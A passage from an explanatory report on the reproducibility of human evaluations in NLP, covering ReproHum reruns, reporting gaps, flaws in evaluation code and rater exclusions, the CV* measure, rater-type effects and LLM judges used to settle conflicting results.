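| Total number of raters | 14 | 23 |
| Items per rater | 13 | 24 |
| Whether raters had to be native speakers | 10 | 24 |
| Whether raters saw definitions of the criteria | 5 | 25 |
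| Whether raters had instructions beyond the basics | 3 | 23 |
| Whether raters did a practice task | 2 | 24 |
| Whether raters had a training session | 1 | 24 |

Papers describe what the raters judged much better than who the raters were or what they had to do. Readers need to know the dataset and the criterion to understand the results at all, but they can follow a table of fluency scores without knowing how the researchers explained "fluency" to the raters.

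The number of raters was also unclear in 59 of the 116 papers from the main search, so only 49% reported it.

A low count in the table does not always mean that important information is missing. Only one of the 26 experiments made clear whether raters were trained, but the authors' replies suggest that most were not. Of the 28 experiments with authors' help, 24 had no training session and the other four remained unclear. If a paper didn't mention training, a team rerunning the experiment would usually have been right to assume there was none.

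A team that left out definitions of the criteria because the paper did not mention them would often be running a different experiment from the original. At least 17 of the 28 experiments gave raters definitions, and only three clearly did not.

Some details were reported but misleading. Several papers described their raters as experts, but when the organisers asked, the authors said the raters were graduate students or colleagues.

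### Why authors could not help

No author replied for 71 of the 116 papers. Among those who did reply, 16 could not send the outputs or the form, and in eight cases the correspondence stalled. The most common explanation was that the author, usually a graduate student at the time, had left and nobody had kept the files. Some authors at companies could not share information for business reasons. Belz and colleagues do not count how often each reason came up.

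The missing replies are harder to interpret. The organisers found a working address for an author of every paper but one, so outdated addresses explain few of them. The email told authors that other laboratories might rerun their evaluation. Some may not have wanted the scrutiny, and others may have been busy. Some of the papers were four years old by then, and a request made soon after publication might have drawn more replies.

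Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, surveyed 149 NLP and machine learning researchers in 2022 and 149 in 2024. In the second survey, 108 had carried out a human evaluation in the previous five years, and 36 of them had tried to rerun one. (The text gives this share as two thirds, but the chart and later counts show one third.) Of the 36 who had tried, 26 had trouble getting the full details of the design, 22 found some conditions impossible to recreate, and 17 found that tools or other resources were no longer available.

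Respondents were more positive about their own work. In 2024, 57% agreed that others could easily recreate it without contacting them. According to the survey's chart, 66% always or frequently published full details of their human evaluations, including the interface and instructions. People who answer a survey on reproducibility may share more than most, and the first question covered all kinds of research. Still, these answers are so far from the 5% that many researchers probably overestimate how much they disclose.

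### How far these figures apply

The random check supports the 5% figure only loosely, because with one success in 20 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. The conclusion that most evaluations cannot be repeated from public information is much safer than the exact number.

The search terms also excluded papers that call their raters "annotators" or "judges" and never mention "participants", and those papers may describe their evaluations better or worse. Over 90% of the 116 papers involved English. Only nine were about machine translation, so the study provides little direct evidence on translation papers, which are the ones Zouhar and Kocmi had in mind.

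To count an experiment as repeatable, the organisers wanted the original outputs and form, although a team could sometimes reconstruct a simple form well enough. They also warned that even an experiment with all 22 properties clear might be impossible to recreate.

No later team appears to have written to authors across a whole sample of papers. The 2026 audits suggest that newer papers report more about their raters, but the audits did not test whether anyone could rerun the evaluations. Belz, Thomson and colleagues write in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (2025) that authors still share too little despite conference checklists, but they give no new count. One paper in that round had published its scores only as a bar chart, so the team rerunning its evaluation had to estimate them by counting pixels.

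#### Rerunning an experiment with gaps

ReproHum went ahead with its reruns but had to relax its standards. In the first batch, the organisers tried to settle every unclear detail so that each rerun would match the original as closely as possible. By the second batch, they had given this up as "ultimately infeasible" (Belz and Thomson, 2024, *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*). Instead, when a detail was missing, the laboratories proposed a solution, the organisers approved it, and both laboratories rerunning that experiment used it.

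This makes the two reruns comparable with each other but makes a difference from the original harder to explain. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser reran a fluency evaluation with limited information about the original and no access to its pool of raters or their individual responses. They could not reproduce the results. The original finding may have been unreliable, or the rerun may have differed in a way nobody could see.

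### Flaws in the experiments that could be checked

After receiving the materials for the six chosen experiments, the organisers began to find mistakes in them. In 2023, Belz and colleagues reported that only one of the six was free of the problems they listed, and that they were still finding more. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reported flaws in all six.

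The later paper also covers error-prone rating forms and ethical flaws, which the earlier list does not. But each of the six experiments has at least one flaw of another kind, so the broader definition does not explain the change. The researchers probably checked further and found a flaw in the last experiment that had seemed to have none.

| Kind of flaw | Experiments affected (of 6) |
|---|---|
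| Unsound exclusion of raters or ratings | 3 |
| Coding error | 2 |
| Incorrect reporting | 2 |
| Error-prone rating form | 1 |
| Ethical flaw (publishing crowd workers' IDs) | 1 |

#### Coding errors

One script was supposed to prepare texts from four systems and a human writer for comparison, but it loaded the second system's file twice and never loaded the third's. Raters would have seen the second system's texts under two labels. The original team told Thomson and colleagues that they had introduced the mistake while documenting their code after the experiment. If so, the published scores are unaffected, but a second team using the published script would have run the wrong experiment.

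Another program counted the factual errors that raters had marked, but it kept only the last error in each sentence. If a sentence about a basketball game had both the wrong score and the wrong day, the program counted one error. In Thomson and colleagues' example, four marked errors become three. A system that makes several errors in one sentence would look more accurate than it is.

#### Excluding raters and ratings

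Researchers may need to exclude careless raters, but they should set the rule before seeing the ratings. In one experiment, researchers barred some raters for failing improvised attention checks but kept the work those raters had already done. They could not say exactly what the checks had been. In another, the researchers kept only the ratings of the person they considered most experienced.

An experiment that was not among the six chosen shows how excluding scores can create agreement. Four raters scored each sentence from 0 to 2, and the authors removed any score more than one median absolute deviation from the median. If the scores are 1, 1, 2 and 0, the median is 1 and the distances from it are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which have a median of 0.5. The rule keeps only scores between 0.5 and 1.5, so it removes the 2 and the 0, and the two remaining raters agree perfectly. The usual limit of three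 deviations would keep all four scores.

#### Numbers that do not match the data

One paper reported 50 inputs for each of two conditions when there were 50 in total across both. Another gave different percentages for the same system in its text and in a figure. Some mistakes affected the main results, and Belz and colleagues mention published figures that made systems look better or worse than they were.

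A similar problem appeared in the second batch, where two teams recalculated one study's scores from the original raw responses. According to Belz and Thomson, neither team's results matched the published ones or each other's. The raw responses alone were evidently not enough to determine how the authors had calculated their scores.

#### How much the flaws matter

Some results may still be correct even though every experiment had a flaw. Publishing workers' IDs, for example, is an ethical failure but does not change the scores. Thomson and colleagues do not report how much each flaw changed the results, so readers cannot tell how many conclusions would still hold if the flaws were corrected.

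Six experiments also can't show how common flaws are. Finding flaws in all six would be compatible with a true rate of only 54%, even if the organisers had chosen the experiments at random. The sample was limited to experiments whose authors had kept their files and were willing to share them. As Thomson and colleagues argue, there is no reason to think that experiments nobody can inspect have fewer flaws.

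### What a fuller description would catch

A fuller description would expose some of these flaws, but mostly after the ratings had been collected. For example, if a paper reports discarding ratings more than one deviation from the median, a reviewer can object, and the researchers can redo the analysis if they kept the raw data.

Other flaws stay hidden because authors describe what they believe they did. In one of the six experiments, the authors meant to show items in random order, but a randomisation mistake prevented it. They could have filled in a detailed datasheet and still written "random order". A second team following that datasheet would then run the intended experiment rather than the one that produced the published scores.

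In *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, Reiter explains why reviewers miss such problems. They rarely have access to the code, and a bug would be hard to spot even if they did. They would need to try a rating form to judge it properly, and checking the reported numbers would require the data files and time to understand them.

Thomson and colleagues cite a study of trials submitted to an anaesthesia journal, which found flaws in 44% of trials with individual patient data available and 2% of those without. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but such a large gap suggests that reading a paper is a poor way to find errors in its data.

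### Proposed remedies

Thomson and colleagues make eight recommendations, including code review, safer rating forms and sharing raw responses. Most are standard practice in other fields, but there is little evidence on how well they work for human evaluations.

#### Pilots and simple tests

A pilot, a small trial run before the real evaluation, could have caught the problem with a rating form that required people to type a list of scores, one per sentence, into a single cell. The researchers noticed it when people entered two scores for a text with three sentences. A drop-down menu for each sentence would prevent this mistake.

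Automatic tests can catch other errors before any rater starts work. For example, a test that the outputs in each comparison differ would have caught the script that loaded one system twice. Nobody has measured how many errors pilots and tests prevent in practice.

#### Preregistration

In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses, design and analysis plan before they collect data. Specifying which ratings to exclude makes it harder to invent an exclusion rule later, and writing the plan may reveal problems while they are still easy to fix. Preregistration would not prevent coding errors, and it helps only if someone compares the finished paper with the plan.

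In psychology, where preregistration is more common than in NLP, preregistered studies more often include a power analysis and tend to have larger samples, but they do not clearly contain fewer statistical errors. Both benefits would still be valuable in NLP, where papers rarely report a power analysis.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) presents objections to preregistration as a dialogue. Preregistration might encourage researchers to claim an idea before doing the work, or discourage them from taking risks. It might even increase p-hacking, which is adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant. These concerns apply more to exploratory research than to a final comparison of three systems, where researchers already know what they want to measure.

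#### Correction after publication

Corrections are rare. From 2013 to 2022, TACL published only one erratum for a flaw in running an experiment, and it corrected a reporting error. The ACL Anthology, where most NLP researchers find papers, still had only the uncorrected version when Thomson and colleagues checked.

Reiter suggests discussion boards monitored by journal staff, as some medical journals have, so that readers can raise problems publicly. Journals could also ask specialists to review statistics and rating forms. Reiter doubts that the large conferences could do much, because they review too many papers in too little time. Public questions would put more pressure on authors than private emails do, but this is untested in NLP. Authors who no longer have their files could not answer public questions either.

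#### Scripted execution

Another proposal is to let a program carry out as much of the evaluation as possible. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, divide an evaluation into steps, each of which turns one set of files into another:

1. Select the items from the systems' inputs and outputs.
2. Show the items to raters and collect their responses.
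3. Exclude responses according to a fixed rule, and replace them if necessary.
4. Calculate the scores, run the statistical tests and produce the results tables.

Researchers can automate everything except the raters' own work, and they can write all the scripts before the first rating arrives. The scripts also serve as an exact record for anyone who wants to repeat the evaluation.

Such records are rare even among cooperative authors. Thomson and Belz examined 20 papers whose authors had shared materials for reruns. Only four had the full inputs and outputs and a record of how the authors had selected items from them. Twelve included the raters' responses, but only four of these also had the code that turned the responses into results. None of the papers that excluded responses (six according to Thomson and Belz's text, five according to their table) recorded how. For most of the others,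 it was unclear whether the authors had excluded any responses.

To demonstrate the method, Thomson and Belz scripted an evaluation of 540 placeholder texts with six ratings each, or 3,240 judgments from 90 simulated raters. They generated three sets of artificial ratings: random scores, a fixed score for each system, and scores that varied around a different average for each system. The script correctly found no significant difference between systems in the random set and clear differences in the other two.

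This kind of dry run is useful because the researchers know what the analysis should find. If it keeps finding differences in random ratings, something is wrong with the code or the statistical test. But the demonstration could not show whether the method reduces mistakes with real raters and deadlines.

Automation would also have reproduced the duplicated system and the undercounted errors on every run, because both were bugs in code. A dry run with artificial ratings might not have revealed the duplicated system, because the scores would have looked normal. Researchers would still need to check that each system's texts reached the raters under the right label.

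## Whether repeated evaluations give the same scores and rankings

Laboratories in the ReproHum project repeated published human evaluations 22 times for the 2024 and 2025 rounds of ReproNLP. In 11 of these repeats, every pair of systems kept its original order. Across all 22, 116 of 154 pairs (75%) kept their order, compared with about half expected by chance. The scores often changed a good deal even when the order stayed the same.

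These totals add the results Belz and Thomson reported for 2024 to those Belz and colleagues reported for 2025. ReproNLP is a shared task, in which several teams work on the same problem and the organisers compare their results. It followed two smaller rounds, called ReproGen, in 2021 and 2022.

### How close a repeat comes to the original

One number cannot describe how well both the scores and the ranking held up in a repeat. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out a measure for each kind of result:

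- For a single score, such as one system's average fluency, CV\* measures how far apart the original and repeated scores are.
- For a set of scores, correlations show whether the systems that did well in one experiment also did well in the other. Pearson's r uses the scores and Spearman's ρ only their order. Both run from −1, an exact reversal, to 1.
- For labels on individual items, the usual measures of inter-rater agreement apply, and each experiment counts as one rater.
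- For findings, P is the share of system pairs that both experiments put in the same order. Three systems form 3 pairs, and six systems form 15.

The formula for the first measure is

CV\* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s\* / m × 100,

where n is the number of scores, m is their mean and s\* is their standard deviation with a correction for small samples. For two scores, the correction divides the ordinary standard deviation by 0.798. Researchers first shift the scale so that it starts at 0.

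Yao and colleagues (2022), for example, built a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Raters gave it 4.71 for readability on a scale from 1 to 5, and raters in a 2025 repeat gave it 3.85. The calculation has three steps:

1. Shifting the scale turns the scores into 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28.
2. Their ordinary standard deviation is 0.608, and 0.608 / 0.798 = 0.762.
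3. CV\* is (1 + 1/8) × 0.762 / 3.28 × 100 = 26.14.

With only two scores, CV\* is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their mean. Here the gap is 0.86, which is 26% of the mean of 3.28.

Belz and colleagues call a CV\* of up to about 10 good for a human evaluation, 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. These limits reflect what repeats have achieved so far, not how much variation a researcher can safely ignore. Other fields have very different norms. According to *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021), the figure is typically below 10 for enzyme tests and 20 to 50 for tests on living cells. Scores from automatic metrics repeat more closely than human ones, but not always exactly. The rerun in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) gave slightly different scores from the original, with an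 average CV\* below 2 for each system.

#### Where CV\* misleads

CV\* is larger near the bottom of a scale, because the same gap between scores is a larger share of a smaller mean. Gu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank two summaries of a long document, so a system's average rank lies between 1 (always first) and 2 (always second). Their system averaged 1.38 in the original evaluation and 1.27 in one repeat. Shifting the scale to start at 0 turns these into 0.38 and 0.27, which give a CV\* of about 34, considered poor reproducibility. Scoring the distance from last place instead would turn the same judgments into 0.62 and 0.73, with a CV\* of about 16.

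CV\* can be extreme for counts of rare errors, even when the ranking mostly holds. Kasner and Dušek (2022) counted repetitions in the output of six systems and found none in three of them. The reproduction found 13, 9 and 10 in those three. CV\* is 199.40 for each, and it would be the same if the reproduction had found only one repetition. The average CV\* over all six systems was 149.72, the worst in ReproNLP, yet 11 of 15 pairs of systems kept their order. Three of the other four pairs were tied at zero in the original.

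The rank measure P is less informative when there are few systems. With two systems, P can only be 0 or 1. With three, a random ranking preserves the order of every pair one time in six.

### The first repeats, in 2021 and 2022

Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *The ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Human Evaluations in NLG*, compare four repeats with their originals.

| What raters judged | Mean CV\* |
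|---|---|
| Dutch football reports from one system | 11.9 |
| Company descriptions from seven systems | 22.2 |
| Croatian translations from three systems | 29.2 |
| Reports on students' progress, with and without cautious wording | 72.3 |

The two middle rows show why a single measure is not enough. The company descriptions have the lower CV\*, but their order changed so much that Spearman's ρ was between 0.14 and 0.52 on the four criteria. In the translation study, raters marked more errors in the repeat in 11 of 12 comparisons, but 10 of the 12 pairwise ranks stayed the same.

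The last study tested whether native and non-native speakers of English react differently to cautious wording. In the original, native speakers clearly preferred one style, while fluent non-native speakers were close to neutral. In the repeat, both groups preferred the same style about equally strongly. The results may differ because the original used 25 students as raters and the repeat used 11 of the researcher's colleagues, who may have cared less about degree results.

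In the second round, error marking was the hardest kind of evaluation to reproduce. *The 2022 ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLG* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2022) reports a mean CV\* above 34 for all four repeats of this kind and below 12 for the others. In one of the four, the original two annotators repeated their own work, and CV\* was still 34.3. With two new annotators it was 39.2. The comparison is imperfect because the original pair first worked from a shared understanding, and instructions were written only for the repeat.

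### The 2025 results

In 2025, ReproHum laboratories sent in eight repeats of six experiments, all in English.

| What raters judged | Repeats | Mean CV\* | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries in another language | 1 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning of paraphrases | 2 | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both |
| Readability of story questions and answers | 1 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
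| Meaning of sentences rewritten in a new style | 1 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of long-document summaries | 2 | 33.89 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 1 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

Scores matched most closely for the evaluation by Bai and colleagues (2021), which had the lowest CV\* of any human evaluation in ReproNLP. Seven raters picked the best and worst of four summaries, and a system's score was the share of times it was best minus the share of times it was worst. No score changed by more than 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the evaluation was repeated.

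Hosking and Lapata (2021) asked raters which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the top system scored 58, then 57 in both repeats. None of the four systems' scores changed by more than eight points.

In the repeat evaluation of the story questions by Yao and colleagues, all three scores fell but their order stayed the same, and the CV\* was 25.85. An earlier repeat by another team, in 2024, also preserved the order but had a CV\* of only 4.79. Whether the scores' reproducibility counts as good or medium therefore depends on the repeat.

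#### The three that went wrong

Reif and colleagues (2022) had raters score rewritten sentences from 0 to 100 on how well they kept the original meaning. When the evaluation was repeated, only 6 of 15 pairs of systems kept their order. Four of the 9 changes are less serious because those systems had scored within 1.5 points of each other in the first evaluation, including one exact tie. The other five all involved a paraphrasing system that fell from first place with about 90 points to last with 46, which is too large a drop for close scores to explain.

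The two repeats of the experiment by Gu and colleagues disagree with each other, and CV\* is misleading about which one matches the original.

| Experiment | Gu and colleagues' system | Rival system |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| First repeat | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Second repeat | 1.49 | 1.46 |

A lower rank is better, so the first repeat confirms the original result and the second reverses it. But the first repeat's scores differ more from the original's, with a CV\* of 43.46 compared with 23.25 for the second.

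Ties seem to explain this. Without a tie, one summary gets rank 1 and the other rank 2, so the two averages add up to 3. A tie gives both summaries rank 1. The averages add up to 2.95 in the original and the second repeat but to 2.60 in the first repeat, which implies ties in about 40% of comparisons instead of 5%. These ties pulled all the average ranks in the first repeat towards 1, where CV\* is most sensitive.

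August and colleagues (2022) had two raters, who could use the internet, check scientific definitions for factual errors. Both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems. When new raters repeated the evaluation, the shares were 57%, 51% and 54%. At least one new rater found an error in 78% of each system's definitions. The new raters found many more errors in the first two systems' definitions and little difference between the three systems.

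### Which designs repeat well

Belz and colleagues bring together 26 results from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 rounds and look for features that go with a low CV\*. They report that experiments with more raters, fewer response options and relative judgments (choosing or ranking rather than scoring one output at a time) tend to do better. Two of the three counting tasks have by far the worst results. Grouping their figures gives these medians:

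| Feature | Results | Median CV\* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more raters | 14 | 13.2 |
| Fewer than 7 raters | 12 | 27.5 |
| Up to 3 response options | 17 | 15.7 |
| More than 3 response options, excluding counts | 6 | 26.4 |
| Relative judgments | 11 | 20.5 |
| Direct ratings | 10 | 18.2 |
| Counting | 3 | 84.8 |

The advantage of relative judgments depends on whether one compares means or medians. Belz and colleagues compare means, which are 16.4 for relative judgments and 23.1 for direct ratings, but the medians slightly favour direct ratings.

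Experiments with relative judgments also tended to have more raters. Nine of the 11 had seven or more, compared with two of the 10 with direct ratings. Those two had a CV\* of 3.44 and 10.46, better than the median of 14.55 for the nine. Among experiments with fewer than seven raters, the two with relative judgments had a CV\* of 28.16 and 33.89, and the eight with direct ratings had a median of 26.36. Relative judgments therefore have no clear advantage in CV\* among experiments with similar numbers of raters.

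The pattern for raters is stronger because it also appears in the rankings. In the 2024 and 2025 repeats, 87% of system pairs kept their order in experiments with at least seven raters, compared with 67% in those with fewer. There are exceptions. Lin and colleagues (2022) used only three raters to judge summaries of Chinese customer service conversations, yet CV\* was below 10 on all three criteria.

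The poor results for counting are partly due to the measure. In an experiment by Puduppully and Lapata (2021), the same raters counted facts in computer-written basketball reports that the match data supported and facts that it contradicted. CV\* was 11.88 for supported facts and 84.78 for contradicted ones, which were far rarer. But there was also real disagreement. In the human-written reports, raters originally found an average of 0.07 contradicted facts, while the two repeats found 1.53 and 0.66.

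#### Problems with the combined results

The 26 results come from only 18 papers, so several rows share raters and texts. Some results have one repeat and others two, which makes their CV\* values hard to compare. The list also omits at least one result that failed to reproduce. It includes the social acceptability ratings from Gabriel and colleagues (2022), with a CV\* of 10.46, but not the overall quality ratings from the same repeat. Belz shows that the order of the three systems for overall quality reversed completely, with a CV\* of 44.83.

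One good result depends on an assumption. Lux and Vu (2022) asked raters which of two synthetic voices sounded more natural, in two separate comparisons. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) gives a CV\* of 41.08 for the data as they stood, or 14.55 if the labels of the two comparisons were accidentally swapped. A swap seems likely, but nobody has confirmed one, and the combined list gives only the lower figure.

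A system can also move from last place to first even when CV\* is medium. In another experiment by Puduppully and Lapata, crowd workers compared basketball reports from five sources, including a simple program that fills in templates. The template program came last for grammar, coherence and conciseness in the original experiment and the first repeat, but first on all three in the second repeat. CV\* was between 20 and 23, so these three results count in favour of using many raters.

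A proper test of the patterns above would change one feature of an evaluation and keep the rest fixed. Belz reports a comparison close to this for an automatic essay scorer. Four runs with the same test data and random seed had a mean CV\* of 8.7, and four with different data and seeds had a mean of 14.9. ReproHum planned something similar for human evaluations but has not published it, so the patterns are a reasonable basis for advice but not established causes.

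### Whether better descriptions would be enough

The ReproHum laboratories had detailed information from the original authors, yet in half of the 2024 and 2025 repeats, at least one pair of systems changed order. Poor description therefore cannot be the only reason that human evaluations fail to reproduce.

Some details of the original experiments may still have been unclear, which could explain why repeats gave different results. Experiments with two repeats allow a partial check, because in the 2024 and 2025 rounds both laboratories filled any gaps in the same way. If an undescribed detail caused the difference, the two repeats should differ from the original but agree with each other. Missing information about the original therefore cannot explain disagreement between the repeats.

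| What raters judged | Original and first repeat | Original and second repeat | The two repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of paraphrases (Hosking and Lapata) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning of paraphrases (Hosking and others, 2022) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Fluency of scientific definitions | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Fluency of controlled text | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 12 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
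| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Overall quality of long-document summaries | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Only the evaluation of fluency in controlled text fits the missing-detail explanation. Dinkar and colleagues could not reproduce this evaluation, and the second laboratory failed to reproduce the same two of its four findings. The scores in the two repeats correlate at 0.75 with each other but at −0.36 and 0.07 with the original. The original raters called two texts equally fluent in 33% to 40% of comparisons, while raters in the repeats did so in 19% to 23% and 28% to 32%. An unrecorded instruction about ties or a different group of raters could have caused this difference.

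In the last three rows, the two laboratories contradict each other. The meeting summaries are the clearest case, because with 21 pairs the result depends less on chance. The two repeats agreed on only 11 of the 21 pairs, about as many as expected by chance. The reference summaries scored 4.70 out of 5 in the original evaluation and 4.60 in the second repeat, but only 2.40 in the first repeat. With four raters and ten summaries per system, one or two unusual raters could have shifted the results considerably.

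The reversal for the template program in 2023 is larger but harder to interpret. Belz and Thomson could not explain it, and they acknowledge that labs in that round did not always follow the original study closely. Some used a different interface, told raters the study was a repeat, or recruited a very different number of people.

According to Thomson and colleagues, the same experiment can give different results when repeated because the items or raters differ, or because somebody made a mistake. They suggest combining many comparable studies in systematic reviews, as medical researchers do, but such reviews barely exist in NLP. Belz doubts that the field has enough studies of the same precise question to make such reviews possible.

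#### Designs that did repeat

The first three rows of the table and the near-perfect match for Bai and colleagues show that human judgments can be stable. In the two paraphrase experiments and the one by Bai and colleagues, raters only had to compare each output with a source text and choose between the outputs. All six pairs also stayed in the same order in a 2024 repeat in which people ranked simplified medical texts by how easy they were to understand, with a CV\* of 5.95.

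However, a simple response format doesn't guarantee repeatable results. Evaluators of the definitions by August and colleagues only had to answer yes or no, but judging whether a scientific statement is true takes knowledge and effort. Belz and colleagues also observe that mentally demanding evaluations tend to be less repeatable.

These results do not show how much a poor description harms reproducibility, because no team has repeated the same evaluation both with and without the authors' help. They also exclude evaluations that nobody could rerun.

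There is little direct evidence on translation. Apart from the Croatian study, the main example is a program that marks words wrongly added to or left out of a translation. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated the program's evaluation, and three of the four CV\* values were between 15 and 20. Belz and Thomson left the experiment out of their comparison because the original analysis script had a bug and the two laboratories had handled the bug differently. None of the experiments in these rounds used DA, MQM or ESA by name.

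### Using LLM judges to break ties

When a repeat evaluation contradicts the original, another repeat with human raters would help show which result is the exception, but it takes time and money. In 2025, Belz and colleagues tried LLM judges instead. For each item, they used as many different models as the original evaluation had raters, gave them the raters' instructions with minimal changes, and combined the answers as the original had. If they could not extract an answer from a model's output, they filled in a random one.

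They did this for the three experiments with conflicting results. For the scientific definitions, the models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the definitions from the three systems. The original evaluation put the systems in the same order (16%, 33% and 67%), while the repeat had found almost no difference between them. This is useful evidence because the task has correct answers, which the models may have learned or be able to derive.

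For the long-document summaries, the models ranked the same system higher as the original evaluation and the first repeat did, but only by 0.02, with average ranks of 1.33 and 1.35. The second repeat had favoured the other system by a larger gap of 0.03, so the models' rankings do little to resolve the disagreement.

For the rewritten sentences, the models agreed with the original human experiment on 10 of 15 system pairs and with the repeat on 9. They ranked the disputed paraphrasing system second of six. Belz and colleagues suggest that both human experiments may be inaccurate.

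The case for this method rests on earlier work by Huidrom and Belz, who found in five sets of experiments that LLM judges agreed strongly with one repeat and disagreed with the other. This does not show that the repeat they agreed with was the correct one. Models trained on similar text may share preferences, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent laboratories. The method is also partly circular, because LLM judges need checking against human ratings.

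LLM judges are most useful when answers are either right or wrong. When the aim is to learn which text people prefer, an LLM cannot show which of two groups of people is more typical. Belz and colleagues note that a repeat evaluation whose results are in the minority was not necessarily badly run, since its raters may have been unusual.

### After the 2025 round

Belz and colleagues wrote that the 2025 edition of ReproNLP was probably the last, and there is no sign of one in 2026. The main funding for ReproHum had ended in May 2024. Reproducibility work continues elsewhere, but with different aims. The BlackboxNLP (2026) workshop held a reproducibility challenge in which teams could test whether published methods also work on other models and tasks. Teams could add a human evaluation of how useful a method is, but the challenge did not ask anyone to rerun a published human evaluation with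 new raters.

Researchers in other fields also use CV\*. *RecourseBench* (2026) uses it to compare repeated tests of programs that show people what to change to get a different decision from an algorithm, but those scores are computed automatically.

Eight of the 26 results in the combined list are still based on a single ReproHum repeat. They include the best match, the summaries by Bai and colleagues, and the unresolved dispute over the rewritten sentences. Belz and colleagues were still waiting for the second laboratory to repeat the evaluation of those sentences.

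## How raters, sample size and task design change the result

Professional translators and crowd workers can rank the same translation systems in different orders, and so can two small groups of the same kind of rater. The main comparisons of experts with crowd workers date from 2015 to 2021 and cover systems much older than today's. Studies from 2024 and 2025 focus more on how to choose items, divide the work and present the task.

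Random noise varies from one run of an evaluation to the next and shrinks as researchers add raters and items. A systematic shift comes from the instructions, the type of rater or some other fixed part of the study, so it pushes every run in the same direction, and more judgments of the same kind do not reduce it. For example, if crowd workers tend to mark down free translations, adding more crowd workers will narrow the margin of error but will not remove that tendency from the scores.

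### Professionals and crowd workers

For their 2021 study, Freitag and colleagues had people re-rate ten sets of translations from WMT 2020 in each of two language pairs. Human translators wrote three of the English–German sets and two of the Chinese–English ones. Besides the MQM judgments, the researchers collected scores from 0 to 6, once from crowd workers and once from professionals who did no MQM rating. The counts below come from the published rankings.

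| Ratings | English–German pairs in MQM order | Chinese–English pairs in MQM order |
|---|---|---|
| Official WMT scores | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

Professionals using a simple scale almost reproduced the ranking from MQM, which marks errors in detail, while crowd workers using the same scale did not. The choice of raters therefore affected the ranking of these systems more than the choice between the two methods.

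Crowd workers gave one judgment per segment and professionals gave three, so random noise may explain part of the difference. Noise is less likely to explain the rankings of the human translations. Professionals ranked all of them above every machine translation in both language pairs, but the only human translation included in the official Chinese–English scores came last of nine. One English–German set of human translations, a deliberately free paraphrase, came third with professionals, fifth with crowd workers and tenth in the official scores. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

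The official scores are a poor test of rater type because much else differed. The English–German raters were researchers and translators rather than crowd workers, and they rated different documents for different systems. After quality control, fewer than half of the English–German segments had a rating on average.

There is also no independent proof that the MQM ranking is correct. Two separate pools of six professionals agreed on it, but they may share preferences that ordinary readers don't. Still, most automatic metrics matched the MQM ranking better than the official human scores did, so a weak human evaluation is not necessarily better than a good metric.

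#### A case where the crowd did well

In *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (2015), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues used only crowd workers to repeat WMT's 2012 evaluation of translation between Spanish and English. They used deliberately damaged translations to check whether each worker was self-consistent, and did not require workers to agree with experts.

The resulting rankings were in line with the official ones and, with a similar number of judgments, separated more systems. The cost was about $40 per system for each language direction and quality criterion. The official judges, mostly researchers who had entered the competition, were not very consistent. Across all language pairs in 2012, their kappa was 0.33 for agreement with each other and 0.41 for agreement with their own earlier judgments of the same items.

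The two studies may have reached different results because translation systems improved. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that the evidence for crowdsourcing came from older systems and may not apply to better ones. An untrained reader can spot a garbled sentence but needs more skill to notice that a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither study had the same crowd rate output from both old and new systems.

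### Crowd workers reading stories

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested how crowd workers rate short stories. They took 200 prompts, each with one story by a person and one by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They ran the evaluation of the human stories on three different days, with the same requirements but new workers each time.

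The human-written stories averaged 3.37 for likability on the first day and 3.73 on the second. GPT-2's stories, rated by another group, scored 3.42. A team that collected its human baseline on the first day would have found GPT-2's stories slightly more likable than the human ones, but collecting it on the second day would have reversed that result.

The workers were much better at telling human stories from GPT-2's when they rated both stories for a prompt side by side. Karpinska and colleagues also gave the stories to three English teachers, who rated the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later. The table shows how far the human stories scored above GPT-2's.

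| Criterion | Crowd, rated separately | Crowd, side by side | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
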